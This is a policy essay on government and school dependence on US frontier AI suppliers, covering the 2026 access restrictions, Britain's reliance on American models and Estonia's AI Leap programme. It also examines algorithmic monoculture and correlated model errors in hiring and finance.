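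Fable's return on 1 July ended this problem for most users, because it came back for everyone at once. *The Digital Sovereignty Brief #4* (informationmatters, 2026) reports that most of OpenAI's customers were still waiting for GPT-5.6, which Commerce cleared for public release on 9 July, twelve days after the restrictions began. britishprogress concludes that the United States now has a "de facto licensing regime", because people can use the strongest models only if the US government agrees. The qualifier "de facto" matters because Anthropic describes its new arrangements with the government as voluntary and still wants Congress to write formal rules.

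### Britain's reliance on American models

American customers can vote against a government that cuts them off or, like Legion, sue it in their own courts. Foreign governments have neither option in practice. Britain, for example, is a close US ally with strong AI research of its own, but it had no say over when access ended or resumed.

The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of the British government, has disclosed that ten of its eleven AI tools run on US models. It withheld its continuity plans, which would show how staff are supposed to keep working if those models become unavailable. Secrecy may be sensible, since an attacker could use the plans to find where the government is weakest, but it also prevents Parliament and the public from judging whether the plans would work.

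The effect of a shutdown would depend on the tool. The Cabinet Office's *Assist* describes a chatbot that helps government press and communications staff brainstorm, write first drafts and review their work. If Assist stopped working for a week, staff could write their own first drafts, as they did until recently. Consult, which sorts the public's responses to consultations, would be harder to replace during a large consultation, when a department may have tens of thousands of replies to read. The June restrictions did not apply to GPT-4o, the older OpenAI model behind Consult, but they showed British departments that a model they rely on could become unavailable.

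The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee treated the order as a warning in its report *Science diplomacy* (2026), published on 7 July. According to Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*, the committee used the restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI to show how precarious Britain's position was. Its chair, Chi Onwurah, said that without a realistic plan the country risked having its access "cut off at the whim of its partners".

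The government's policy is for Britain to gain leverage by controlling enough important parts of the AI industry that others need it too. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended this approach the next day in evidence to the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). He said Britain should first secure enough of the inputs it cannot make, and that he had negotiated for 100,000 AI chips to come to the country. He said it should then buy from more suppliers and build its own technology in selected areas, such as chip design and AI for drug discovery. The government was not trying to spend large sums on a frontier language model, he said.

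This plan deals better with a shortage of chips than with an order like the one Commerce issued in June. Chips in a British data centre cannot run Fable or GPT-5.6 unless the American owners supply the weights. They can run open-weight models, which would keep many services going at lower quality. More suppliers would protect Britain if one company failed or raised its prices, but would not protect it from a US order if they were all American. Between 12 June and 9 July, the US government held back the newest models of both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a department under contract with both could have lost its first choice and its replacement.

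Britain might deter such an order if it made something that American companies could not do without. That would take years, and it would work only if officials in Washington weighed the risk of British retaliation. On 12 June they acted so quickly that they cut off American companies along with everyone else, which suggests they had given little thought to the consequences for customers.

### What losing access might cost

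In August the Cabinet Office asked the business department to assess urgently what would happen to Britain's economy and security if people and companies lost access to frontier AI. Lumenova AI's *A Preview of Everyone’s Problem* (2026), citing the Financial Times, said the work should take weeks. Two months after the shutdown, officials were therefore still trying to work out how large the risk was, although government departments had already built tools on American models.

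By then, economists at the International Monetary Fund had published an estimate of the effects of a milder problem, a rise in the cost of using foreign AI. In the baseline of *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom* (Bellon, Deb and colleagues, 2026), AI raises British output by 3.26% within five years. If restrictions add 25% to the cost of adopting foreign models, many firms choose not to adopt them, and the gain falls to 0.54%. The difference is worth about £82 billion a year.

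The economists then assumed that firms had a British alternative that delivers 90% of the foreign model's benefits and is exempt from the restrictions. It would recover roughly half of the loss, about £40 billion a year. If restrictions raised the cost of foreign models by 40%, the whole near-term productivity gain would disappear, and the British alternative would recover about £57 billion. Bellon and colleagues compare these sums with the government's commitment of just over £2 billion to AI, and conclude that investing in domestic capacity is valuable insurance. They recommend spending on data centres, skills and computing power, and advise against copying frontier models.

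The £82 billion is growth Britain would miss, not a fall from its present income. The result relies heavily on the 90% figure. Bellon and colleagues call it conservative, but they report that a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek scored only about 74% as well as the frontier on a broad index of abilities. If a British model did no better, firms would gain less by switching to it.

A sudden shutdown would cause a different kind of harm from higher prices, because firms can plan for price rises. On 12 June customers had less than five hours to plan. A model of gradual adoption over five years leaves out immediate disruption, such as payments a bank cannot check that night or letters a benefits office cannot send the next morning. For a short shutdown, the costs of this disruption could be much smaller than £82 billion, and they would fall mainly on organisations without a working backup.

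The University of Surrey addressed this more directly in proposals it published in response to the June order. It recommends that governments list the loss of frontier AI in national risk registers, cover it in purchasing terms, and negotiate guarantees of access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. Anthropic's contracts could not have kept Fable running for foreigners in June, because the company had to obey the order. A treaty might have given Britain a right to notice or an exemption, although the United States could still have invoked national security to override it.

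The purchasing terms are easier to put in place. Before signing a contract, a department could require the supplier to show that its tool also works with a model the department can run on its own computers, such as a company's open-weight model or a publicly built one like Switzerland's. The backup would probably write worse summaries, but staff could test it on an ordinary working day to find out which tasks it handles well enough before they had to rely on it.

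## Estonia's national programme for AI in schools

In 2025 Estonia started AI Leap (TI-Hüpe), a programme to bring AI into every upper secondary school. The name recalls Tiger Leap, which put computers and internet access into Estonian schools in the 1990s. In a survey from early 2024, 90% of upper secondary pupils had already used AI for their studies, according to *Tehisaru ajastul ei tohi ükski õpetaja jääda üksi* (2026), an article in the teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht. Without an official tool, pupils would probably have used ordinary ChatGPT at home with no guidance, since a ban would have been hard to enforce.

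### Who chose the suppliers

According to the Estonian Ministry of Education and Research's *Estonia Announces A Groundbreaking National Initiative*, the plan came from the president's Digital Council, the education ministry and several entrepreneurs, including Taavet Hinrikus, Jaan Tallinn and Kaarel Kotkas. A new foundation was to run it. OpenAI (2025) announced its part in the programme on 25 February, before the founders had settled the foundation's tasks, members or funding.

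AI Leap listed Anthropic, Google and Microsoft alongside OpenAI as companies it was negotiating with, and it planned to test ChatGPT and Gemini that summer. By autumn it had deals with OpenAI and Google. Riin Saadjärv, who heads education technology at the ministry, would have liked a European product too. In The Innovator's *Estonia’s AI Leap*, she says the ministry talked to the French company Mistral, but that its product "was not at a point to offer what we want". Estonia is still willing to negotiate with any European company whose model meets its criteria.

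The programme's organisers chose the companies for the whole country, and schools decide how to use what those companies provide. Principals are responsible for carrying out the programme and for its results (Euronews, 2026).

### The pupils' app

Pupils use an app called Iti, which the programme developed with OpenAI and researchers at the University of Tartu. According to Apolitical, an online network for public servants, ordinary ChatGPT gives a pupil a polished essay about Greek gods on request, while Iti first asks what the essay is for and whether the pupil is short of time. Staff continuously test the app against 19 criteria from Estonian educational psychologists, such as whether it asks pupils to explain their reasoning and prompts them to catch their own mistakes. Iti answers only in Estonian, except in language lessons.

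The Iti app runs on ChatGPT Edu, OpenAI's edition for education, according to GovInsider's *Estonia exercises sovereignty in its ministry-led AI movement for schools*. The original plan was to let pupils choose between ChatGPT and Gemini, and teachers have paid versions of both. Shah (2026), in *Estonia gives high school students free ChatGPT access in pilot program*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that Estonia had developed classroom versions of both products, but descriptions of Iti mention only ChatGPT. OpenAI said Estonia's version would include its latest models, so the model behind a pupil's tutor can change during a school year.

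The first year covered all 154 upper secondary schools, with about 20,000 pupils in grades 10 and 11 and 4,900 teachers. It had a budget of €4 million, half from the ministry and half from private partners such as the telecoms company Telia. That is about €200 per pupil, but the money also had to cover teacher training and research, so the figure doesn't show what OpenAI charges.

Pupils got access in late January 2026, and 7,700 of them had activated accounts by March. Just under half of those used the app each week, or fewer than one in five of the 20,000 eligible pupils. In May the education minister, Kristina Kallas, said about half of the 20,000 were users, according to Fintech Baltic. Teachers were keener. Of nearly 800 who answered a survey that spring, 95% had used AI in their work. Most of them had used ChatGPT, and a third had used Gemini. But the survey was done within the programme's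 own teacher training, so enthusiasts may have been overrepresented.

In September 2026 the programme expanded to vocational schools and to basic schools, which teach younger pupils. Õpetajate Leht's *Kutse- ja põhikoolid ootavad TI-hüpet pikisilmi* (2026) reports that basic-school pupils don't get Iti yet, because the programme is training their teachers first.

### What the contracts say about pupils' data

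The agreements bar OpenAI and Google from training their models on pupils' data and require them to store it in agreed data centres. According to GovInsider, all of this data stays in Europe.

Until December 2025, Estonian schools had no legal basis for using AI applications in formal teaching, and the rules protecting minors' data were an obstacle. Parliament had to amend the law first, so pupils waited months longer than their teachers for access. Ivo Visak, who runs the AI Leap foundation, told GovInsider that another recent law treats a pupil's exchanges with the app as private correspondence. Teachers can't read them without the pupil's explicit consent, even if the pupil has written something worrying. The app is supposed to detect warning signs and direct the pupil to Estonian support services. Visak said pupils use AI tools like "diaries", mixing schoolwork with personal matters,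 so these protections cover both.

These terms are clearer than anything xAI announced for El Salvador's schools, but a ban on training doesn't stop a supplier from learning from pupils' conversations. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a measurement system that the company built with the University of Tartu and Stanford University and is testing on nearly 20,000 Estonian pupils. The system finds "learning moments" in conversations stripped of identifying details, scores how well each one went, and tracks how a pupil's persistence and planning change over months. One of its stated purposes is to "create a mechanism to improve models based on those outcomes".

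This need not breach the contract, because OpenAI could find out which instructions make a good tutor and use them everywhere without training a model on Estonian students' essays. OpenAI plans to release the system for other schools and researchers to use, but knowledge about how teenagers learn from a chatbot is valuable, and OpenAI will have it before its competitors do. Visak acknowledges a "bigger philosophical debate" about whether research on this data is ethical.

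### The supplier's interests outside the classroom

Estonia's organisers knew they had something to offer in return. In an interview on e-Estonia, a site that promotes the country's digital services, a representative of the programme described the country as "a sort of testbed" for new learning applications. President Bukele used the same word about El Salvador. According to Shah, OpenAI reportedly sees Estonia as the first step towards supplying secondary schools around the world.

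The pupils are also future customers. Someone who has spent three years of school with one company's assistant may ask for it at university and then at work. Jessica Tillipman's warning about behavioural lock-in at US agencies seems to apply here, perhaps with more force, because pupils are still forming their working habits. In Estonia, though, the habit came before the programme. The government counted about one ChatGPT account for every four citizens in 2025, and a staff member at a Tallinn school told The Innovator that most pupils "want to use the programs they already use". AI Leap could weaken the habit if it teaches pupils to judge these tools and to do without them when they should. Nobody has yet followed the pupils long enough to find out.

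OpenAI's business with governments affects the classroom less directly. If OpenAI changed its shared model to suit a US agency, Estonian pupils would get the change too. The US restrictions of June 2026 didn't affect the models already in schools, but Estonia has no more control over such decisions than Britain.

A group at the University of Tartu's Centre for Ethics studied risks of this kind for the foundation between January and June 2026 and identified 12, which AI Leap lists. One is "value drift", in which an app controlled by an outside provider may convey values that conflict with those of the Estonian state. Others are price rises, service interruptions, and schools having too little control to fulfil their legal duties towards pupils. The group also warned that the alternative, an app built with Estonia's own skills and infrastructure, might be worse and less secure than a foreign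 cloud service.

The 19 criteria would be a poor defence against value drift because they concern teaching method. If an update made the model vaguer about the Soviet occupation of Estonia, the model could still pass every test by asking good questions, correcting mistakes and encouraging pupils to plan their work. The foundation and the Institute of the Estonian Language also assess how well the models fit Estonia's language and culture, according to Õpetajate Leht's *Tartu ülikooli eetikakeskuse töörühma analüüs toob esile tehisaru peamised riskid hariduses* (2026). This assessment is more relevant, but they would have to repeat it at every update to catch such a change.

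So far, Estonia seems to have kept control of the decisions that matter most under Walzer's theory. Its psychologists decided how a good tutor behaves, its parliament set the privacy rules, and its teachers decide when to use the app. OpenAI controls the underlying model and knows more about it than Estonian officials do, but there is no public evidence that it has used this position to change what Estonian schools teach.

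### Larger purchases and the demand for portable data

Estonia's programme is small in both budget and the number of people it covers. UNSW Sydney, an Australian university, has bought an AI assistant for more than 80,000 students and staff, over three times as many people as AI Leap covered in its first year. The California State University system, another ChatGPT Edu customer, has more than 400,000 students. In January 2026 OpenAI began Education for Countries, a programme whose first members included Estonia, Greece, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates.

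A national school programme reaches minors who have to attend, whereas university students are mostly adults, many of whom can choose a different university or ignore the tool. But a government can obtain terms that a single school could not. Estonia got its own app, a say in how the app behaves and a research programme, probably because it was the first country to sign and OpenAI wanted it to succeed. Countries that sign later may have less bargaining power.

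At UNESCO's meeting on education in September 2026, speakers called for AI systems that outsiders can audit and for data that schools can take to another supplier. Estonia partly meets the first demand, since it can test Iti's answers as often as it likes, but outsiders cannot inspect the training behind them. Moving the data is harder, because the pupil's record is in conversations, and teachers may have built exercises that work only inside one company's product. The University of Tartu uses the same family of products, and its *ChatGPT Education* page advises staff to keep copies of important material elsewhere because data stored in the service may not always remain accessible. The 19 criteria are easier to move, and if Estonia ran them on another company's model, it would learn how much its pupils would lose by switching.

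### What anyone knows about learning so far

It is not yet known whether Iti helps pupils learn. The University of Tartu, Stanford and OpenAI are running a randomised trial that combines standardised tests with pupils' chat logs, and they expected findings late in 2026. So far, AI Leap has reported on take-up. Two of these partners are not neutral, since OpenAI is helping to evaluate its own product and the University of Tartu helped to design the app. Randomisation removes some opportunities for bias, but the partners still choose what to measure. Because every pupil in the two grades could use the app from January, the trial may be better at comparing ways of using it than at comparing AI with no AI.

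Trials elsewhere have been short. OpenAI gave more than 300 college students either a question-asking version of ChatGPT or ordinary web resources to study for two exams. Those offered ChatGPT scored about 15% higher in microeconomics, but in neuroscience the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) reports on Google's trial of its Gemini tutor with 1,763 pupils at 12 schools in Sierra Leone, which lasted eight weeks, too short to show whether any progress in mathematics lasted. Both companies were testing their own products.

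Other findings are less encouraging. The Innovator mentions experiments in Turkey and the Netherlands in which some pupils came to depend on a chatbot and, once they lost it, did worse than classmates who had never had one. Hindustan Times' *What AI is doing to how children learn* (2026) reports that pupils who had a chatbot write their essays scored lower on PISA, the international test of 15-year-olds, unless lessons had taught them to check its work. The PISA data can't show that chatbot use caused the lower scores, because pupils who were already struggling may be the most likely to use one this way. If the link is causal, it supports Iti's design and suggests that teacher training matters at least as much as the software.

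### Whether shared assistants make writing and ideas more alike

An AI tutor could raise every pupil's marks and still leave a country's pupils thinking more alike. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) separates these two effects. A teacher who grades essays one at a time can see that each has improved but may never notice that thirty of them now have the same structure. The paper also suggests that the homogenizing effect may depend on how students prompt the AI, in which case the remedy would be better teaching rather than a different model.

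In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) tested whether an AI assistant makes people from one culture write more like people from another. They asked 118 people from India and the United States to write about culturally distinctive subjects such as food and festivals. Some participants, chosen at random, saw AI suggestions as they typed, and the others wrote alone. The suggestions saved more effort for the Americans than for the Indians, and moved the Indians' writing towards Western styles.

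This is the most worrying result for a small country. Only about a million people speak Estonian, and the models behind AI Leap were trained mostly on text in other languages. But the experiment tested an assistant that finishes people's sentences, while Iti is supposed to make pupils write their own. The finding probably applies better to the ordinary ChatGPT that many pupils still use at home. The experiment also covered only style and cultural detail in a single session, so it doesn't show that pupils would lose a way of writing over several years of school.

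Buying from two companies won't help much if their models give similar answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue that different companies' models do give similar answers. In their best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and the answers seemed to fall into two groups, one around time as a river and a smaller one around time as a weaver. Jiang and colleagues concluded that developers would have to change how they train models, because changing how people use them would not be enough.

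Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined this work and disagreed with most of it. They labelled each metaphor by what it compared time to, and the labels did not support the claim that the metaphors formed two groups. They also objected that Jiang and colleagues had used answers to unrelated questions as the baseline, because two answers to the same question will always look more alike than that, whoever writes them. Some extra similarity remained in a fairer comparison, and they left open whether the "hivemind" is real. They also found that prompting reliably made the answers more varied, so a school might be able to reduce the problem through its own instructions.

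The best evidence about students comes from a randomised experiment with undergraduates, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026). Some students had access to AI while they studied and wrote an essay, and a week later everyone wrote another essay without it. The researchers used cosine similarity to measure how alike the essays were. Software turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its content, and two texts whose lists point in the same direction score 1. Without AI, the essays averaged 0.788, and access to AI changed that by 0.003, which is indistinguishable from zero. The researchers could detect AI-written text in the first essays, so students had used the tool without their essays becoming noticeably more alike. The researchers found no effect in the second essays either.

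The researchers suggest that open-ended essays allow many good answers, whereas tasks with one best answer, such as customer support, push everyone towards it. The measure may also miss some similarities. All the students wrote from the same reading material, so their essays were already very similar, and a single score for content may not detect that thirty essays make their points in the same order. So far, the evidence that AI narrows students' writing is weaker than the headlines imply and depends a lot on the task.

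None of these studies measured political views. The writing assistants that shifted attitudes in the experiments by Williams-Ceci and colleagues were deliberately slanted. A shared style is not enough to conclude that Estonian teenagers will come to share opinions.

### The case for the programme

The strongest argument for AI Leap is equality. Without the programme, some families would pay for the best models while others used the free ones, and pupils with good study habits would get more out of either. For this reason, Estonia gave every upper secondary school access from the start. But access alone does not make schools equal. In Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru* (2026), a participant in AI Leap's student programme who visited five schools and interviewed 22 pupils and 11 teachers says that the gap between schools was the biggest surprise, and that people at some of them didn't know how to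 create an account.

Supporters also point out that teachers decide whether and how to use the app in their lessons. The foundation says it isn't trying to increase use for its own sake, and groups of teachers in each school meet to compare what works. Teachers' control is a real safeguard, but the privacy law limits it. A teacher can check a textbook before the lesson, but can't see what Iti told a pupil unless the pupil agrees. The law is probably still right, given what pupils confide to the app, but it means that someone other than the teacher has to check the answers, for example by asking the app thousands of test questions before each update.

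Even before AI, a national curriculum and a few approved textbooks gave most pupils in a country the same account of photosynthesis and of the Second World War. A chatbot is less uniform in one respect, because a curious pupil can ask about anything. But an AI tutor gives each pupil a different text that nobody else sees, whereas anyone, including parents and journalists, can read a textbook. The supplier can also change the tutor's answers to all pupils overnight, while a textbook stays the same until its next edition.

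Competition gives Estonia some protection against a bad deal. It already has contracts with OpenAI and Google, its teachers know both products, and OpenAI has a reason to keep Estonia happy because it hopes to sell to other countries. If prices rose sharply, Estonia could move Iti to Gemini, though it would have to rebuild and retest the app. But both suppliers are American, so switching would not protect schools from an order by the US government, and the best-known European alternative was not ready when Estonia asked.

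## Hiring and financial markets: many institutions relying on the same models

The evidence that a shared assistant makes pupils' writing more alike is weak, and a pupil whose essay resembles a classmate's suffers little harm. The stakes are higher for job and loan applicants, who lose their second chance when one institution repeats another's mistake. Researchers have also studied algorithmic monoculture more closely in hiring and finance than in schools.

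The term "monoculture" comes from farming, where one disease can wipe out a crop of identical plants. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) applied it to decision-makers that use the same algorithm, and *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) extended it to systems that share components. The wider meaning suits language models because a bank and a university may build different tools on the same base model.

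### One person, three rejections

Suppose a million people each apply to a bank, a benefits office and a university, and each institution wrongly rejects 5% of them. If the institutions make their errors independently, about 125 people would be wrongly rejected by all three (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 1,000,000). If they make identical errors, that number rises to 50,000.

| Wrong rejections per person | People, if errors are independent | People, if errors are identical |
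|---|---|---|
| None | 857,375 | 950,000 |
| One | 135,375 | 0 |
| Two | 7,125 | 0 |
| Three | 125 | 50,000 |

The institutions make 150,000 wrong rejections in both cases, so the average person receives the same number. An auditor who checked the institutions one at a time would find a 5% error rate at each one and could not tell the two cases apart.

Bommasani and colleagues' 2022 measure distinguishes identical systems from independent ones. It divides the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems' errors were independent. A result of 1 means the failures overlap no more than chance predicts. Here the identical systems score 400, which is the 50,000 people they all fail divided by the 125 expected from independent errors.

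Systems can have a high score without being identical. Suppose all three misread the same 0.5% of files, which accounts for a tenth of each system's errors, and the rest of their errors are independent. About 5,100 people would then get three wrong rejections, roughly 41 times the number expected by chance.

Identical errors also affect fewer people, wrongly rejecting 50,000, whereas independent errors wrongly reject 142,625 people at least once. Monoculture in this example concentrates the same number of wrong rejections on fewer people, and whether that is worse depends on how much a second chance would help. Someone refused by one bank can often borrow from another, but someone refused a loan, a benefit and a university place may have nothing to fall back on. Bommasani and colleagues argue that the harm depends on the setting. For example, would-be lawyers who have not passed the bar exam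 should be rejected everywhere.

Researchers have tested whether sharing components makes systems fail the same people. In one experiment, models used US census records to predict whether a person had a job, how their income compared with the poverty line, and whether they had health insurance. In some sets of models, all the models were trained on the same people's records, while in others each was trained on different people's records from the same source. Across three datasets, sharing records generally increased the overlap in failures, though not in every run. On a German credit dataset, error rates were nearly the same either way, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed the difference.

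Sharing a base model had mixed effects on how much models' failures overlapped. Two models that detected earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities had more overlap in their failures when the researchers trained them from scratch than when they built both on CLIP, a general image model. In tests on text, failures overlapped more among models that left the base model's weights unchanged than among fine-tuned ones. The base models were small by today's standards, but the results suggest that two tools built on the same model don't necessarily fail the same people.

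### How a better algorithm can leave every firm worse off

Monoculture can lower the quality of decisions even when nothing unusual goes wrong. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, picking in random order. Each firm can rely on its own hiring manager or on an algorithm that a vendor sells to both. The algorithm is more accurate than either manager, but it gives both firms the same ranking, whereas the managers rank candidates independently.

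In an invented example, three candidates are worth 12, 6 and 0 points to either firm. A manager ranks them correctly 50% of the time, and the algorithm does so 53% of the time. Otherwise, each puts them in random order. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

| This firm uses | Rival uses its own manager | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own manager | 7.63 | 7.57 |
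| The algorithm | 7.77 | 7.59 |

Each firm gets a better result from the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it. Each then ends up with 7.59, when each could have had 7.63 if both had kept their managers.

Whichever firm picks second bears the loss. It gets the candidate the algorithm ranked second if both firms use the same ranking. If its own manager ranks the candidates instead, it gets the manager's first choice unless the rival has already hired that person. On average, the first choice from a separate ranking is better than the second choice from a ranking the rival has already used.

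Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can happen at any level of human accuracy if the rankings meet two conditions. One is the preference for a fresh first choice. The other is that a firm does better when a less accurate rival picks before it, because that rival leaves better candidates.

The proof starts with an algorithm exactly as accurate as the managers. A firm whose rival uses it would rather keep its own manager. The algorithm's accuracy then rises until that firm would do equally well with either. At that point, both firms would be better off if both used their managers, because each would face a weaker rival. If the algorithm is slightly more accurate still, both firms adopt it, even though both would do better if neither did. A similar effect occurs in traffic, where a new road can slow every driver down.

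In the example, the loss is only about half a percent. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the largest possible loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) likewise argues that the loss is modest when firms can choose freely whether to adopt a common technology. It adds that a shared algorithm could average the estimates that many firms would otherwise make separately, and so match or beat them all.

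This is a good reply to the claim that monoculture must make decisions worse, but it only works if someone has collected those separate estimates, and a vendor that trains one model on one set of data has not. Both arguments also concern the total value of decisions, which can stay high while the same few people lose every time.

### Three million applicants and one vendor

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of real decisions. It uses records from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for large employers. The records cover 3.37 million people and 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Pymetrics could not edit or veto the research.

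Applicants played 12 or 16 online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks and speed of thought. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The model did not recommend 41.8% of applications, and recruiters were unlikely to look further at those. If someone applied for another job that used pymetrics within 330 days, the company reused their earlier game results.

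The researchers found 42 models in use at more than one company. Someone who applied to two companies that shared a model could think each had assessed them separately, when the same calculation had decided both cases. Few people applied to such a pair, so most of the study concerns different models that one vendor built in the same way from the same games.

Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation. If decisions were independent, the figure would be only about 3%, a rough estimate based on the average rejection rate. Of those who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation. The researchers used a more careful baseline, calculated from each position's actual rejection rate, and repeated rejection exceeded it at every number of applications.

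The researchers then simulated what would have happened if people had applied more widely. A model always gives the same answer for the same game results, so pymetrics could run 939 sampled applicants through 495 models. Even the least successful applicant was recommended by 52 of them. But nobody applies for every job. When the simulation limited people to jobs linked to their actual choices, they needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

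The team checked whether independence is a realistic baseline using an earlier experiment, in which economists sent 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies. Repeated rejections in that data closely matched what independent decisions would produce, which suggests that ordinary hiring gives people nearly separate chances. The comparison is imperfect because the economists designed the fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing, so employers had little reason to agree about who was best. Real applicants differ in ability, which may explain some of the agreement among pymetrics models.

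The study cannot show how much, because it has no separate measure of applicant quality. It also has no record of whom the employers hired. The pymetrics games may behave differently from software that reads CVs, and the data end in 2022, so the models studied are not the language models employers can buy today.

### What the vendor's averages concealed about race

US regulators compare the share of applicants that an employer selects from each racial group. They may investigate if one group's rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's and the gap is statistically significant. When results were averaged over all positions, pymetrics passed this test. Its models recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 90%.

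The result changes when each position is analyzed separately. Among positions with enough data, 10.6% fell below the threshold for Black applicants and 5.3% for Asian applicants. Some of these positions were popular, so together they received 26% of all applications from Black candidates and 15% of those from Asian candidates. If the models had recommended both groups at the rate of the most successful group, about 11,500 more applications from Black candidates and 29,300 more from Asian candidates would have advanced.

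Such a gap can prompt an investigation but does not prove that an employer broke the law. The data on race were also incomplete, since about 60% of applicants had not stated theirs. The finding still complicates audits of shared software. New York City requires bias audits of hiring algorithms, and its guidance appears to let a vendor pool data from many employers. Good results at one employer can then hide a problem at another. It makes sense to check each position for discrimination and to track whether the same people are rejected repeatedly across positions, because a vendor's overall average would not reveal either problem.

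One vendor can also serve both private and public employers. Bommasani and colleagues note that by May 2023, more than 60% of the hundred largest US companies and eight of the ten largest federal agencies used algorithms from HireVue, another screening company. A person whom such software consistently misjudges could lose job opportunities in both sectors.

### Errors that rival language models share

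If pymetrics models overlapped because one company built them, an employer might try to avoid the problem by choosing another supplier. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how much models from different suppliers differ, comparing more than 350 language models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. Because two good models agree on many right answers, the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and measured how often they chose the same wrong answer.

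| Set of answers | Models | Same wrong answer, on average | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford's HELM leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face's leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models agreed more if they came from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more with one another, even after the researchers controlled for company and architecture. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although nobody has publicly disclosed a connection between them.

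Models can easily agree more often than random guessing would predict, because question writers include wrong answers that look right. Some questions also contain mistakes. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes 160 questions that all 37 tested models got wrong. In some cases, the models agreed with one another because the official answer was wrong. Such flaws make the overlap look larger than it is, though they do not easily explain why models from one company agree more than other models do.

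Kim and colleagues then simulated hiring, with 20 language models scoring 60 CVs against 30 job descriptions. Each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If 20 firms picked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. If every firm had used the same model for the same job, they would all have interviewed the same applicants, and 75% would have got no interview.

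Variety among suppliers helps a great deal but falls well short of independent judgement. A benefits office and a bank that buy from several providers would gain some protection from each other's errors, but less than the number of contracts suggests. The right target is also above 0.3%, since some CVs are a poor fit for any firm offering that job.

Monoculture did better in a second simulation, where firms had to fill their vacancies and each firm could hire one person and each person could take one job. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked better when all firms used one model, because the favoured candidates had many offers to choose from. Firms did best with the newest models from different companies, whose accuracy mattered more than their similarity. The newest models in the study date from late 2024. Today's models may agree with each other more if accuracy and agreement still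 rise together, but the study did not test them.

### Why separate makers make the same mistakes

Engineers faced this problem long before language models existed. Some safety-critical systems run several programs, written by separate teams for the same job, so that the majority can outvote a faulty one. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that such programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986).

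Students at two American universities separately wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a missile-defence problem. Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million test cases. Each program was very reliable, but two or more failed on the same case 1,255 times, far more often than if their failures had been independent, and eight failed together on two of those cases.

Although the programmers had not copied one another, they made mistakes on the same parts of the problem because those parts were harder. The same can happen with the bank, the benefits office and the university. Suppose 10% of applicants have complicated files. Each institution's system gets half of those wrong and makes no other errors, so each still has an error rate of 5%. Even if the three systems have nothing in common and err independently on every complicated file, all three will fail the same 12,500 people,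 which is 100 times the number in the first example.

A second model may fail on the same files as the first, which weakens the case for separate suppliers. It also weakens some of the evidence against monoculture. Human clerks would struggle with complicated files too, so finding that three AI systems fail the same people does not show that a shared component caused it. A fair test would compare the AI systems with the human decisions they replace. Bommasani and colleagues tried this with the 83,000 made-up applications, but they could not compare the same applicants under both methods.

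### Warnings from central banks

In finance, one institution's error can change the conditions that others face. If many banks use a model that underestimates the risk of a certain kind of loan, they all make too many of those loans. If many funds sell an asset at the same time because of their models' output, its price falls, which can force others to sell.

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to the whole financial system, warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* (April 2025) that AI trading strategies could lead firms to take similar positions and act alike under stress, which would amplify a shock. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), the committee was also examining the use of AI in banks' and insurers' core decisions and the risk of problems at AI service providers. An outage at a provider would be enough to cause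 problems, even if firms' AI systems made different judgements.

A year later the Bank was still working out how large the trading risk is. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, rejected a parliamentary committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait-and-see" approach. She wrote in her letter, quoted in PYMNTS's *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability*, that the Bank was working with foreign counterparts to simulate how AI traders might worsen a crisis by herding.

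The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks, raised a different concern in June 2026. Its *Progress and peril* (2026) says that optimism about AI has fuelled large investments, and that doubts about whether these can last are among the dangers to the world economy. Investors could all lose money on AI companies at once even if each investor used a different model. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) cites earlier analyses that did raise the worry about correlated models, by the BIS, the OECD and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators.

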